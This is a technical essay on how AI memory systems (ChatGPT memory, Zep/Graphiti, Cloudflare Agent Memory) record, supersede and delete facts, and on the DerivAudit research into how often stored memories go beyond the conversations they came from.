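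| Select "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | The chats |

Deleting only the chat leaves the saved memory without its source evidence, just as deleting a session does in Claude Managed Agents. If the designer instead deletes a saved memory about Halden's currency but keeps the chat, the evidence remains, and the system may derive the fact again. OpenAI warns that if a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. A memory that returns this way could have the same claim and source evidence as the deleted one, and the user might reasonably think the deletion had failed.

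OpenAI describes what "Delete and turn off memory" does to the information shown in the summary, but not what it does to remembered details that the summary leaves out.

### Version history and the older list

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), an update in October 2025 let Plus and Pro subscribers view and restore earlier versions of their saved memories on the web. An earlier *Memory FAQ* from OpenAI explained that users could choose the version by date. If the Singapore trip had been in the designer's saved list, this version history might have shown whether it was there on 2 July. It would not have proved that the model read the entry, because the same update let ChatGPT move less important memories into the background.

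OpenAI now says that version history depends on plan and platform, and mentions it only for saved memories, not for the memory summary. Users can switch back to the older list where that option is available. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember, since ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail of past chats. The move to a summary also left a gap in the lineage of older notes. *ChatGPT's New 'Dreaming' Memory, Explained* reports that some users found their detailed lists condensed into a paragraph, and that OpenAI has not explained exactly how it carried the old entries over.

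OpenAI turns the new memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Enterprise with Regulated Workspace. Administrators can enable it, but they must then keep patient data out of it because OpenAI's business associate agreement doesn't cover the feature. US health privacy law requires this contract from companies that handle patient data for a healthcare provider. OpenAI's stated concern is the contract, and it doesn't mention auditing.

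### Current memory and inspectable memory

OpenAI argues for synthesis on the grounds that a list goes out of date unless its owner maintains it, which few people do. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) quotes the company's example of two contradictory saved notes, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle", although both can be true. The right training advice depends on which came later and how bad the sprain is. With a list, the model has to work this out each time it answers. A background process can work it out once and write, for instance, that the user has paused training because of an injury. This is more useful if it is right, but if the user is still training, the summary is wrong and no longer includes the two notes that would have shown that this was a guess.

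Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, while a wrong assumption by the system is much harder to see and can affect every later answer. It still recommends leaving the feature on. Willison objected to the 2025 design because users could no longer browse the notes and delete unhelpful ones. He also had to rerun a test of whether a model could tell where a photo was taken, after realizing that it could take the answer from earlier chats. Glasp, which sells a note-taking tool, makes the fullest complaint about auditing. It says that users could go through the old list item by item but now read a report about the record.

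Glasp's comparison is fair to the 2024 list, but it skips the 2025 profile. That profile had no summary page, so Willison needed a special prompt to see it. The summary and Sources are an improvement on it, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* presented them as giving users more visibility. The larger loss came in 2025, when ChatGPT began to use a profile that people couldn't open. The 2026 redesign made part of that profile readable, but it also moved most of the remembering away from the list.

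A background process could keep a memory current without hiding its past by saving each rewrite as a new version, with a date and a list of the chats it used. Anthropic's dreams, for example, leave the old store intact by default. *Reviewed my ChatGPT memories after OpenAI updated dreaming today* (Reece, 2026) calls the text files that OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses for memory "fairly transparent". Keeping old versions makes privacy harder to protect, however. If a user deleted a medical detail, OpenAI would have to erase it from months of old versions too, as developers must with a saved password in Claude Managed Agents.

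## Zep and Cloudflare: deciding when two facts are one

OpenAI hasn't explained how ChatGPT decides whether a new chat repeats or changes something it already remembers. Two memory services for developers, Zep and Cloudflare's Agent Memory, publish much more about this decision. Both keep the original messages, use a language model to extract short facts from them, and compare each new fact with those already stored to see whether it repeats an old one, replaces it or adds something. In session 12 of the invoice example, the extraction step skipped this comparison, so the euro request was stored twice.

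If the designer's agent had used Zep, the service should have matched the repeated request to the existing fact and added Halden's email as a second source. Cloudflare's service would have replaced the old fact with a new one that listed only the newer session as its source, and kept the old one as history. Either way, the agent would have one current fact about Halden's currency.

### Episodes, entities and facts in Zep

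Zep is a company that sells a memory service built on Graphiti, which is open-source software. Graphiti stores memory as a graph, a network of points joined by lines. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe the graph's three layers in *Zep*. The bottom layer holds episodes, the source evidence, which can be chat messages, passages of text or structured data records. The middle layer holds entities, which are the people, companies and things that a model finds in the episodes, and facts, which are lines between two entities. For example, "Halden wants invoices in euros" could be a line from Halden to euros that stores the sentence and its dates. The top layer groups closely connected entities and summarizes each group.

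Zep's *How Graph Creation Works* sets out what happens to a new episode:

1. A model extracts the entities and the facts that connect them.
2. A separate pass dates the facts, where the source gives enough information.
3. A model matches each entity with those already in the graph, or creates a new one.
4. A model compares each fact with existing facts.
5. A model updates the summaries of the entities.

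The fourth step decides whether two facts are the same. A copy of Graphiti's code on Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, shows that the model must return two lists: the existing facts that the new one duplicates, and those it contradicts. Either list can be empty, and if both are, Graphiti adds the new fact to the graph without affecting the others.

Each fact has its own list of source episodes, which makes tracing easier than in a text file. In the case of Marlow's Word invoices, the auditor had to compare file versions to find the session that introduced one line. Zep's founder likewise argued in *Citation Needed* (Chalef, 2026) that once an agent has changed lines in a file, it is hard to tell which sources justified the changes.

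The link from a fact to its episode is still approximate. Graphiti gives the model the four preceding messages as context, but Zep's published code links the fact only to the episode being processed. If the agent asks "Should I bill Halden in euros?" and the designer replies "Yes, from March", the fact may point only to the reply. An auditor would then have to read the earlier messages to learn what the designer agreed to.

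### Why one source pointer per fact is not enough

When a program copies a value from one database to another, a single source label records exactly where the value came from. Zep gives three reasons why such a label fails for facts a model writes.

The first is that several sources can yield one fact. Zep keeps both the designer's message and Halden's email. A store with room for only one source would have to ignore the email or overwrite the message with it. Ignoring the email would hide the only written statement from Halden, and overwriting the message would make it look as if the agent had no basis for the euro invoice it sent in session 6.

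The second reason is that entities merge. Suppose a contract names "John Smith" as Halden's accounts manager, and a later email comes from "J. Smith". Graphiti searches the existing entities for similar names and summaries, and a model judges whether any of them is the same person. If one is, the model writes an updated name and summary. In Graphiti's code, the existing entity keeps its identifier and gains the facts from the email. It then links to both the contract and the email. If the merge kept only one set of links, some of Smith's facts could no longer be traced to their source.

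A wrong merge does more damage. If Zep merges J. Smith with John, who prefers email, but J. Smith is Jane Smith, who prefers phone calls, the two preferences seem to contradict each other. Zep may then mark John's preference as outdated because of a true statement about Jane. Separating the two people later means rereading every linked episode, reassigning the facts, restoring John's preference and rewriting the summary. Zep says it prefers to leave two entities when the identity is unclear, because wrong merges are hard to undo.

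That caution has a smaller drawback. Rasmussen and colleagues search for duplicate facts only among those that connect the same two entities. If "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same person but remain separate entities, the claim that he manages Halden's accounts could be stored as two facts with one source each. An auditor who counts sources would then underestimate the evidence for it.

Contradiction is the third reason. When Halden switches back to dollars, Zep marks the euro fact as invalidated instead of deleting it, which is a form of supersession. The fact's list of source episodes grows again because, according to Zep's *Episode metadata projection*, it includes the episode that first produced the fact, any that repeated it, and any that invalidated it. But the documented field contains only identifiers, so an auditor must open the episodes to find out which support the fact and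 which contradict it. The time of invalidation helps, because the episode responsible should have arrived shortly before.

### When the fact held and when Zep learned it

In the Singapore example, the designer couldn't find out in September what ChatGPT's memory had held in July. Zep can show this kind of history for facts, because it stores two pairs of dates with each one. According to Zep's *Facts*, one pair marks when the fact starts and stops applying in the world, and the other marks when Zep creates and invalidates it.

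Suppose the designer tells the agent on 20 February that Halden wants euros from 1 March. On 20 June the designer mentions that Halden went back to dollars on 1 June.

| Date stored | Euro fact | Dollar fact |
|---|---|---|
| Starts applying (`valid_at`) | 1 March | 1 June |
| Stops applying (`invalid_at`) | 1 June | none |
| Zep creates it (`created_at`) | 20 February | 20 June |
| Zep invalidates it (`expired_at`) | 20 June | none |

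If the agent sent an invoice in euros on 10 June, the currency was wrong, but nobody had yet told the agent about the change. With only the first pair of dates, the agent would appear to have ignored a correction. To reconstruct what Zep held on 10 June, an auditor selects the facts that Zep had created by then and not yet invalidated. The auditor must also ignore the euro fact's end date, which Zep added ten days later.

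This works only for facts still in the graph, and it doesn't show which facts the agent retrieved. It doesn't cover summaries either, because Rasmussen and colleagues attach the four dates to facts, and the model rewrites entity summaries as new episodes arrive.

A model also has to infer the dates in the first pair. Zep should infer a start date of 8 May from "Bob started working at Acme one week ago" in a message of 15 May. This is harder when an old document arrives late. The designer might paste in last year's contract, which allowed Halden 60 days to pay, without mentioning its age. Zep could date the 60-day term from the day of the message and invalidate the current 30-day term, because Rasmussen and colleagues give priority to information that arrives later. The auditor would need to open the episode and look for the contract's date. Zep warns that its dates do not establish that a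 fact is true.

### The penicillin allergy

Zep illustrates its source links with a medical assistant that retrieves the sentence "Patient has a penicillin allergy". The sentence links to three episodes: an export from the hospital's electronic health record, a PDF lab report, and a chat in which the patient filled in an intake form. It reads the same whether a doctor diagnosed the allergy or the patient mentioned it in passing. In an earlier version of the example, from Zep's *Context You Can Trace, Filter, and Trust*, the health record also rates the allergy as severe and names the doctor who confirmed it. The retrieved sentence leaves out both details, so a clinician has to follow the link to find them.

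When adding an episode, a developer can tag it with details such as its source system and whether a clinician has verified it. Zep makes these tags readable on every fact that comes from the episode. Suppose the health record and the lab report are verified and the chat is not. Whether the allergy counts as verified depends on which mistake is worse. Missing an allergy could kill the patient, so one verified source should be enough to block a prescription, and arguably even an unverified source should be. For a fact such as "Consent is on file for the procedure", operating without consent is the worse mistake, so the agent should require every source to be verified.

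Zep presents the AND and OR conditions in its search as the way to choose between these policies, but its documentation states that a fact passes a filter if at least one of its episodes meets the conditions. AND therefore requires a single episode to meet all the conditions, such as being both verified and from the health record, but does not require every episode to be verified. The annotated version of Chalef's talk makes the same correction and says that the consent rule needs a separate check.

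A separate check of the fact's tags can fail too. Zep combines the tags of a fact's episodes into lists of distinct values, so the allergy fact would have both "true" and "false" under "verified". But if the developer forgot to tag the chat, the list would contain only "true", and the fact would look fully verified. A safe program fetches every episode listed for the fact and treats any without the tag as unverified.

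A further problem is that Zep lists the episodes that contradict a fact together with those that support it. Suppose the patient's chat is the only source for the allergy, and a verified test later rules it out. Zep marks the allergy fact as invalidated and adds the test to its episodes. A search for facts with a verified source would then match the allergy fact, even though that source contradicts it. The fact's end date is the only warning, so the agent must check it.

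### What survives when a source is deleted

According to Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph*, deleting an episode removes a fact only if no other episode is associated with that fact. If the patient asks for the intake chat to be erased, the allergy stays in the graph because it also came from the health record and the lab report. "Patient prefers contact by chat" is deleted because the intake chat was its only source.

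Graphiti's code did not always follow this rule. In a version from March 2026 or earlier, the function `remove_episode` deletes every fact that lists the episode first, even if other episodes support it. A patient who fills in an intake form before the hospital adds its records could therefore erase the allergy warning by having the chat deleted. If the chat is not first, the fact survives, but its list still contains the deleted chat's identifier. According to Zep's later account, `remove_episode` keeps facts with other support, so the company may have changed the function. Developers can test their own copy by adding two episodes that state the same fact and deleting the first.

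Other versions handle deletion differently. According to an earlier edition of Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph*, deleting an episode also deleted all its facts. Server code for Graphiti on Glama deletes the episode but leaves every fact in place. A developer who writes the blog mdproctor had assumed that Graphiti's delete command would also remove the derived facts, and found that it didn't.

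| Rule | Allergy, if the chat was the first source | Allergy, if the chat was a later source | Contact preference, from the chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep's earlier documentation | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Graphiti's `remove_episode`, March 2026 or earlier | Deleted | Kept | Deleted |
| Zep's current documentation | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| Graphiti's server code | Kept | Kept | Kept |

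Even the current rule leaves traces of the deleted episode, because Zep does not regenerate the names and summaries of entities that other episodes also mention. If the patient mentioned a past addiction in the intake chat, the patient's summary may still mention it after the chat and the fact are deleted. Anyone checking that an erasure request succeeded therefore has to search the summaries as well as the facts.

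Deleting an episode in Zep also doesn't restore the facts that episode invalidated. If a patient types "I'm not allergic to penicillin" by mistake and has the message deleted, the record still shows the allergy as ended. A program that retrieves only current facts would miss the allergy.

Keeping contradicting episodes on the list can also leave a less obvious trace of deleted data. In the case where a test ruled out the allergy, deleting the chat leaves the test associated with the fact. Under the documented rule, the fact therefore survives, even though the chat was its only support and the test contradicts it. The patient's deleted statement stays in the graph as an outdated fact.

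### How far the paper and the code bear Zep out

Most of this account comes from the vendor. The paper and the code confirm the basic design, which has two-way links between facts and episodes and a map that redirects facts when entities merge. Rasmussen and colleagues tested how well Zep answers questions about past conversations but left testing the links to future work, so the paper has no results on how often a link leads to the right message.

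The code also shows how links can be missing or misleading. A developer who runs Graphiti can stop it from storing episode text, and every link then leads to an empty episode. Zep's *Episodes* says the company's own service stores episodes verbatim. Graphiti also creates a new episode each time a program submits the same message without an identifier, so if an import runs twice, a fact may gain a second source that only copies the first. An auditor should compare the texts before counting two episodes as separate evidence.

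Developers can also add facts directly. By default, Zep does not compare these facts with the rest of the graph, so a program that adds "Halden wants invoices in euros" may create a duplicate. In Graphiti's code, the function for adding a fact this way does not save a source episode, so an auditor has no episode to trace the fact back to.

Zep keeps some of its provenance outside the graph. In answer to an audience question, Chalef said that Zep traces changes in relevance weights in a separate data structure. The source links may show where a fact came from but not why the agent received it ahead of another.

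### Message identifiers in Cloudflare Agent Memory

Cloudflare, which runs a large content-delivery and hosting network, has a service called Agent Memory that keeps a double import from creating duplicate messages. Cloudflare's *Agents that remember* (2026) explains that the service computes each message's identifier by hashing the session's identifier, the speaker's role and the text with SHA-256, then shortening the result to 128 bits. If a program submits the same conversation again, every message gets the same identifier as before, and the database ignores the copies. Agent Memory launched in private beta and was still in private beta according to the June 2026 documentation.

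If the designer's application corrects a typo in an old message and submits the transcript again, the hash changes and the store keeps both versions. The same email pasted into two sessions also counts as two messages, because the hash also depends on the session.

The formula omits the message's time and position, which should cause trouble when someone repeats a short reply. Suppose the agent asks "Shall I bill Halden in euros?" and later "Shall I delete the old dollar template?", and the designer answers "Yes" both times. If the two replies have the same session, role and text, the store would ignore the second, according to Cloudflare's description. An auditor who relied on the stored messages would see no permission for the deletion, but could find the missing reply by comparing them with the application's own transcript.

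The choice of session identifier therefore matters. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* says that if a developer doesn't supply one, the service derives it from the messages, so the same conversation always maps to the same session. Cloudflare doesn't say what happens when the conversation has grown by a few messages. Developers can avoid the question by supplying their own identifier.

### Topic keys and supersession

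Facts have to change, so Cloudflare matches them differently. A model extracts candidate facts from the conversation, and the service runs eight checks on each, such as whether names and dates are right and whether the conversation supports the fact. It then passes, corrects or drops the fact. It classifies what remains as facts, events, instructions or tasks, and gives each fact or instruction a topic key, a short label such as "editor preference".

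A new fact supersedes an old one that has the same key. The old fact stays in the store with a pointer to the new one, so successive changes form a chain of versions. Events don't form chains, because one deployment or meeting doesn't replace another.

Zep and Cloudflare thus handle the same statements differently:

| New statement | Zep | Cloudflare, if the keys come out right |
|---|---|---|
| Halden repeats that it wants euros | Adds a source to the existing fact | The new fact supersedes the old one |
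| Halden switches to dollars | Invalidates the euro fact and adds a dollar fact | The dollar fact supersedes the euro fact |
| Halden also wants PDF files | Adds a fact | Adds a fact under another key |

In the first row, Cloudflare treats a repetition as a replacement. After session 12, the current fact about Halden's euros would have session 12's identifier, even though the agent sent the disputed invoice in session 6. An auditor needs the older version of the fact to see that the agent had grounds for what it did.

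That version may be difficult to retrieve. The interface in Cloudflare's *Agent Memory* returns seven fields for each memory: its identifier, type, summary, content, session and two dates. None contains the topic key, the pointer to a newer version or the messages from which the model extracted the memory. Cloudflare says it preserves the full history and has promised that customers can export every memory, but it documents no command for reading a chain of versions or listing the stored messages.

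### Two different facts under one key

The designer has two clients. Suppose the model gives "Halden wants invoices in euros" the key "invoice currency", and later gives "Marlow wants invoices in dollars" the same key. Marlow's fact then supersedes Halden's, even though both are true. Both could pass all eight checks, because the checks compare a fact with the conversation and not with other facts under its key.

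The next time the agent looks up Halden's currency, the exact match on "invoice currency" returns Marlow's dollars. Cloudflare also deletes the superseded fact's vector, the list of numbers that lets the software find text with a similar meaning. The original message about Halden remains searchable by its words, but with a low weight. Whether the agent gets the right answer may therefore depend on how it words the question.

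This failure is hard to notice because the evidence is a missing fact. An auditor reading the current facts sees nothing wrong with Marlow's preference and has little reason to look for Halden's. To find the gap, the auditor can start from the transcripts, list what each client asked for, and check whether every request that still stands has a current fact. With access to the chains, the auditor could also look for neighboring versions about different clients. A chain that goes from Halden to Marlow and back to Halden strongly suggests a shared key.

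Developers can prevent this collision by giving each client a separate profile, Cloudflare's term for an isolated memory store. Facts about the same client can still collide. If Halden wants invoices in euros but reimburses travel in dollars, and both facts share a key such as "currency", one would replace the other.

### One fact under two keys

The opposite error leaves too much in memory. Suppose the euro request has the key "invoice currency", but when Halden switches to dollars, the model gives the new fact the key "Halden billing terms". The keys don't match, so the new fact doesn't supersede the old one and both remain current.

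A search for Halden's currency could find both the outdated fact and the newer dollar fact. Cloudflare gives the most weight to an exact match between the question and a topic key, so if the software translates the question into "invoice currency", the outdated fact has the advantage. Cloudflare prefers newer results only to break ties, so the dollar fact may still rank lower.

An auditor can find this error by listing the facts in the profile and looking for pairs that contradict each other. Creation dates show which fact the service stored later, but only the messages show which request still stands. If Halden had merely repeated its request for euros, the two facts would match until someone corrected only one, as with M1 and M3 in the invoice example.

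The auditor needs a record of the search to find out which of the two facts led to a wrong invoice. Cloudflare's recall command returns an answer a model wrote from the search results and a list of candidate memories with their scores. Cloudflare's sample code passes only the answer to the agent and discards the list. A developer who wants an audit trail should save the candidates and their full text when the search runs, since a later search may return different ones.

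### Deleting a Cloudflare memory deletes its source

In Zep, deletion starts with a source and extends to the facts. Cloudflare's command for deleting a single memory starts with the memory and also removes any source messages linked to it. This avoids a problem in ChatGPT, where the chat remains after a memory is deleted and the system could derive the memory from it again.

Cloudflare's documented deletion rule can also remove evidence for a fact the user wanted to keep. Suppose one message from the designer reads "Halden wants euros from now on, and Jane Smith has left its accounts office", and the model extracts a fact from each half. If the designer deletes the fact about Smith, the rule removes the whole message. The euro fact stays in memory without the message that supported it. Unless the designer's application kept its own transcript, an auditor checking that fact would have only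 a session identifier and a date.

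## DerivAudit: testing whether stored memories follow from their sources

Zep and Cloudflare both keep a pointer from a stored fact to an earlier message or session. An auditor can follow the pointer to the source, but the source may not support the fact. If the designer writes "Halden may switch to euros next year" and the stored fact reads "Halden wants invoices in euros", the pointer leads to the right message, but the fact overstates what the designer wrote.

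In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) measured how often stored memories lack support in their source conversations, using a method they call DerivAudit. They took 400 unaltered records from two memory-writing programs and checked each against the conversation up to the point when it was written. For nearly half of the records, the passages that the writer (the model that produced the record) had cited as evidence were not enough. A wider search of the conversation found support for most of these, but about a fifth of all the records remained unsupported.

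### What counts as support

Liu and Zhao break each memory into its semantic obligations, which are the claims, relations and qualifications that must all hold for the memory to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move and of the job, evidence that both really happened, and evidence that the job was the reason for the move. For a memory m with obligations O(m) and a body of evidence E, the test is Y(m, E) = 1 if E supports every obligation in O(m), and 0 otherwise.

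Judges decide whether each obligation is definite enough to be true or false, whether some set of passages establishes it, and whether some set establishes its opposite. A fixed rule then turns their answers into one of four labels: supported, contradicted, insufficient evidence or ambiguous. Missing evidence therefore never counts against a claim, and neither does a later change of circumstances. For example, if Halden returns to dollars in June, that doesn't refute a February note that it wanted euros.

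This is close to the same-claim test from the invoice example, but it runs only in one direction. A source supports a memory if the memory is true whenever the source is, so the memory may omit information from the source but not add any. "Client wants invoices in euros" can pass even though the designer's message also gave a month and a reason.

One record that fails is about Sharon Brown, a user in one of the two datasets. Earlier in the conversation, Sharon aspires to establish a sports academy, and a separate passage describes Sharon's social network as supportive. In the stored memory, Sharon is "actively building" the academy and the network supports that effort.

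| Part of the memory | What the conversation established | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharon has a sports academy in mind | Sharon aspires to establish one | Yes |
| Sharon is building it now | Only the aspiration | No |
| Sharon has a supportive network | The network is supportive in general | Yes |
| The network supports the academy | Nothing connects the two | No |

The wider search found no support for this memory. An agent that reads it in a later session might ask how the building work is going or suggest hiring coaches.

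Other unedited records contain the same kinds of error. A car enthusiast had done engine swaps and suspension work and was "learning about" body modifications, but the memory listed all three as done. Sam was learning to draw and, separately, was frustrated with a new phone. The memory linked the frustration to Sam's progress at drawing. Calvin had made a deal to continue a collaboration with the singer Frank Ocean, but the memory described the collaboration as new, which directly contradicts the source. In each case, an auditor could trace the memory to the right conversation but would still have to read it closely to notice the error.

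### Judging each memory twice

Half of the 400 records came from LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations between two people. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), which also used LoCoMo, reports that each conversation has 19 to 32 sessions. The other half came from HaluMem-Medium, which Chen, Niu and colleagues built to test memory systems (*HaluMem*, 2025). It contains conversations between users and an AI assistant, with an average of more than a thousand turns per user, and covers 10 to 20 years of each user's life.

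Liu and Zhao first had judges assess each memory against only the passages its writer had cited. They then added as many as 12 more passages, picked from the conversation by a keyword search, for a maximum of 16. The judges saw the passages in chronological order and didn't know which ones the writer had cited. The search excluded messages sent after the memory was written, since they can't have been its basis. It also excluded earlier memories, because they come from the same conversation and including them would count its evidence twice, as the dream did with Halden's email about Word files.

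| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Memories with insufficient citations | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those that the wider search supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All memories supported, from citations alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All memories supported, after the wider search | 79.5% | 77.0% |

After the wider search, 17 to 21% of all memories were still unsupported. Nine of the 400 stayed undecided.

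On these data, an auditor who checks only the recorded links and declares a memory unfounded when they provide too little support would be wrong more often than right. One obvious cause is missing context, such as when a fact in Zep links only to the designer's "Yes, from March" and not to the question before it.

Of the 107 LoCoMo memories that their citations supported, 25 followed only from several passages read together, as did 14 of 94 in HaluMem-Medium. An auditor who looks for proof in each linked message separately would wrongly reject these memories.

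Links to sources can also make a bad memory look well supported. For example, Tim said he was learning the violin. When asked about the piano, he said he had been playing for about four months. The memory recorded that he had been playing the violin for four months. The judges accepted this memory when they saw only the cited passages, but rejected it once they saw more of the conversation. It is therefore worth searching beyond the cited passages even when they seem conclusive.

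In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues recommend that every memory write carry its supporting evidence, along with details such as who wrote it and how the source was transformed. Without these, a later check can examine only the memory's wording. But a writer's own list of evidence is often incomplete, so the surrounding conversation must be kept too. Deleting a session in Claude Managed Agents, or a memory and its source messages in Cloudflare's service, can remove passages that would have supported another memory. Nobody can then distinguish a sound memory with poor citations from an invented one.

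The figure of about a fifth is less certain than it looks in the table. The search ranked passages by the words they shared with the memory, so it could miss support that was worded differently, and 12 passages are few for a conversation of a thousand turns. Liu and Zhao counted a memory as undecided if it failed after the search had reached its limit, which removes some of these cases but perhaps not all.

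Models also did most of the judging. Two model instances labeled each record independently, and a third settled their disagreements without knowing which instance had given which answer. Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample. If 4% of all labels were wrong, about 16 of the 391 decided records would be in the wrong group. That could noticeably change the group of 78 memories that failed, though it would hardly affect the 313 that were supported.

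### Using a model to screen memories

A memory service could try to prevent these errors by having a model check each memory before storing it. Liu and Zhao tested this on the 391 decided records with three open-weight models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model checked the records in three ways: against the citations, against the results of the wider search, and against the same results with a list of the memory's obligations to consider.

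| Checker | Evidence and method | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories kept | Kept, of those with incomplete citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations | 84.6% | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| Qwen | Wider search | 80.8% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen | Wider search and obligations | 76.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemma | Citations | 66.7% | 83.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemma | Wider search | 76.9% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
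| Gemma | Wider search and obligations | 59.0% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama | Citations | 83.3% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Llama | Wider search | 89.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama | Wider search and obligations | 88.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

More history clearly helped the checkers keep good memories whose citations were incomplete. It did little to stop bad ones, and Gemma and Llama admitted more of them with the extra history. Even with the list of obligations, the three models admitted 59 to 89% of unsupported memories. Qwen's improvement from 84.6% to 76.9% could be chance, since it was measured on only 78 records.

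With no check, 20% of these 391 memories would be unsupported. At the rates in the table, Gemma's best setting would reduce that to about 13.5% of the memories it let through, and Llama with the same method would reduce it to about 18%. An auditor should therefore not conclude much from learning that a service verifies its memories with a model of this kind. However, none of the three was among the strongest models available when the paper appeared in September 2026, and a better checker might reject more of the unsupported ones.

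Asking a checker to confirm more statements can make it reject supported memories. Liu and Zhao took supported memories and, without changing them, told the checker to confirm two or four further statements that they knew to be true. With four extra statements, Llama's acceptance rate fell from 97.4% to 35.5%, and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%. Qwen's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, although its confidence fell for almost every record.

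Liu and Zhao attribute this to noise that accumulates with each check. Part of it may also be because the extra statements came from other memories of the same conversation, while the checker was given the same evidence as before. If that evidence didn't include the passages behind a statement, the checker would have been right not to confirm it. Either way, a developer who lengthens the checklist to be safe may end up with a store that rejects nearly everything.

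Both kinds of mistake carry through to later answers. In a further test, Liu and Zhao gave a model a correct memory, a distorted one or none, then asked questions chosen so that the model would need the memory to answer them. The failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with the distorted memory than with the correct one, and 93 to 99.5 points higher with no memory. Effects this large are unsurprising for such questions, but in ordinary use the agent may have other ways to find the answer.

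### The distributed-evidence paradox

Suppose Halden moves to a new accounting system in session 2 and asks for euro invoices in session 5. A memory then reads "Halden asked for euros because of its new accounting system". Both events happened and the reason is plausible, but nobody stated it. To catch this error, a checker has to notice that the sources never connect the two events, even though a passage supports each one.

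Liu and Zhao built 70 sets of examples to test this, each with four versions. The evidence was either in one place or spread across the conversation, and it either did or did not establish the relation that the memory asserted. They kept everything else as similar as possible, including the length of the evidence and the unrelated passages around it. When the evidence was spread out and did not establish the relation, Qwen rejected only 8.6% of the memories. Giving the model a list of obligations raised this to 11.4%.

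They then changed the evidence to find out why:

- Removing every set of passages that could establish a true relation turned 88 to 100% of the affected decisions into rejections. The checker was therefore reading the distant passages and noticed when they were gone.
- Replacing the plausible passages behind a false relation with irrelevant text of the same length, in the same positions, reduced acceptance from 65–88% to 0–10%. A long or scattered context was therefore not the main problem. The checker accepted false relations because their ingredients were present.

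The "distributed-evidence paradox" arises because many good memories combine facts from several sessions. A checker must therefore be able to combine those facts, but this also leads it to accept combinations that nobody ever stated.

Two simple remedies have flaws that are clear without an experiment. A checker could score the memory against each passage separately and keep the best score, but it would then reject every memory that needs several passages together to support it. It could also split the memory into separate claims and check each one, but the split can drop the link between them. "Halden has a new accounting system" and "Halden asked for euros" would both pass, while the "because" that joined them would go unchecked. In a separate test on 512 constructed records, Qwen caught 16.5% of unsupported relations when the claims were split this way and 60.8% when it judged the memory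 whole. Gemma caught none with the split and 93.7% without it.

Gemma reached 93.7% on the constructed examples, but it admitted 76.9% of the unsupported real memories after the wider search. This is partly because few of the real memories assert an explicit relation such as a cause. Their errors are more often like the Sharon Brown example, where the wording claims slightly more than the evidence supports. Success on constructed examples is therefore weak evidence that a checker will work in a deployed store.

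Zhang and Li found a similar gap with ConsistencyGate, a screening method in which a model rates five times, from 0 to 1, how well the context supports a new fact. The method stores the fact only if the ratings average at least 0.7. Zhang and Li tested it with planted errors that made half of all candidate facts wrong. On short synthetic texts, only 1.2% of the stored facts were wrong, and the gate kept every correct candidate. On LoCoMo conversations, where the planted errors changed one detail, such as Sweden to Germany, 34.1% of the stored facts were wrong, and the gate kept only 58% of the correct candidates. On another set of real conversations, it kept 93% of the correct candidates, but 36.7% of the stored facts were wrong. These planted errors were arguably easy to catch, since the correct version of each fact was already in memory for comparison.

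### Drift over repeated rewriting

So far each memory has been one step away from the conversation, but consolidation adds further steps. Liu and Zhao followed memories through several rounds of consolidation and counted errors about when something happened and errors about whether it was planned, uncertain or done. For example, "Halden plans to switch to euros in March" could become "Halden is switching to euros" and then "Halden uses euros", which loses the month and states the plan as a fact.

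For memories written by Gemma, the rate of timing errors rose from 8.4% at the first extraction to 69.7% by round 4, and the rate of errors of the second kind rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. For Qwen, the two rates began slightly lower, at 7.0% and 12.0%, and both ended above 90%.

These figures show an increase but not its cause. The set of records, the writers' settings and the number of passages each memory cited all changed from round to round, and these changes may account for some of the increase.

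Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that rewriting itself does damage, in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and reused them on the same puzzles. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the solutions, but when it revised them after each puzzle, its score fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. Both methods used the same correct solutions, so the drop came from the way the model updated its memory.

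Zhang and colleagues measured whether memories remain useful, which isn't quite the same as whether they remain true. A lesson can become too vague to be useful without becoming false. But their preferred remedy, keeping the original episodes and consolidating only when there is a reason to, would also help an auditor. Agents that could choose whether to consolidate kept most of their raw episodes and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate every time. Designs such as Eywa, which keep evidence separate from the beliefs derived from it, follow a similar principle.

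Repeated rewriting can also lose a fact. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows a line about a user's loyalty to a skincare brand in a summary that a model rewrote after each session. In session 8, the line was at word 136 of 340. By session 30, it was at word 1,164 of 1,255 because the model had added new material ahead of it. The model exceeded its word limit in each of the next five sessions, and the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end each time, which removed the line. By session 50, the summary's only mention of skincare was that the user's niece drinks a lot of water for it.

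Nobody deleted that fact, so a log of deletions would have no entry for it. An auditor could find the loss only by comparing saved versions of the summary, and would need the versions from sessions 30 to 35 to tell that a length limit caused it.

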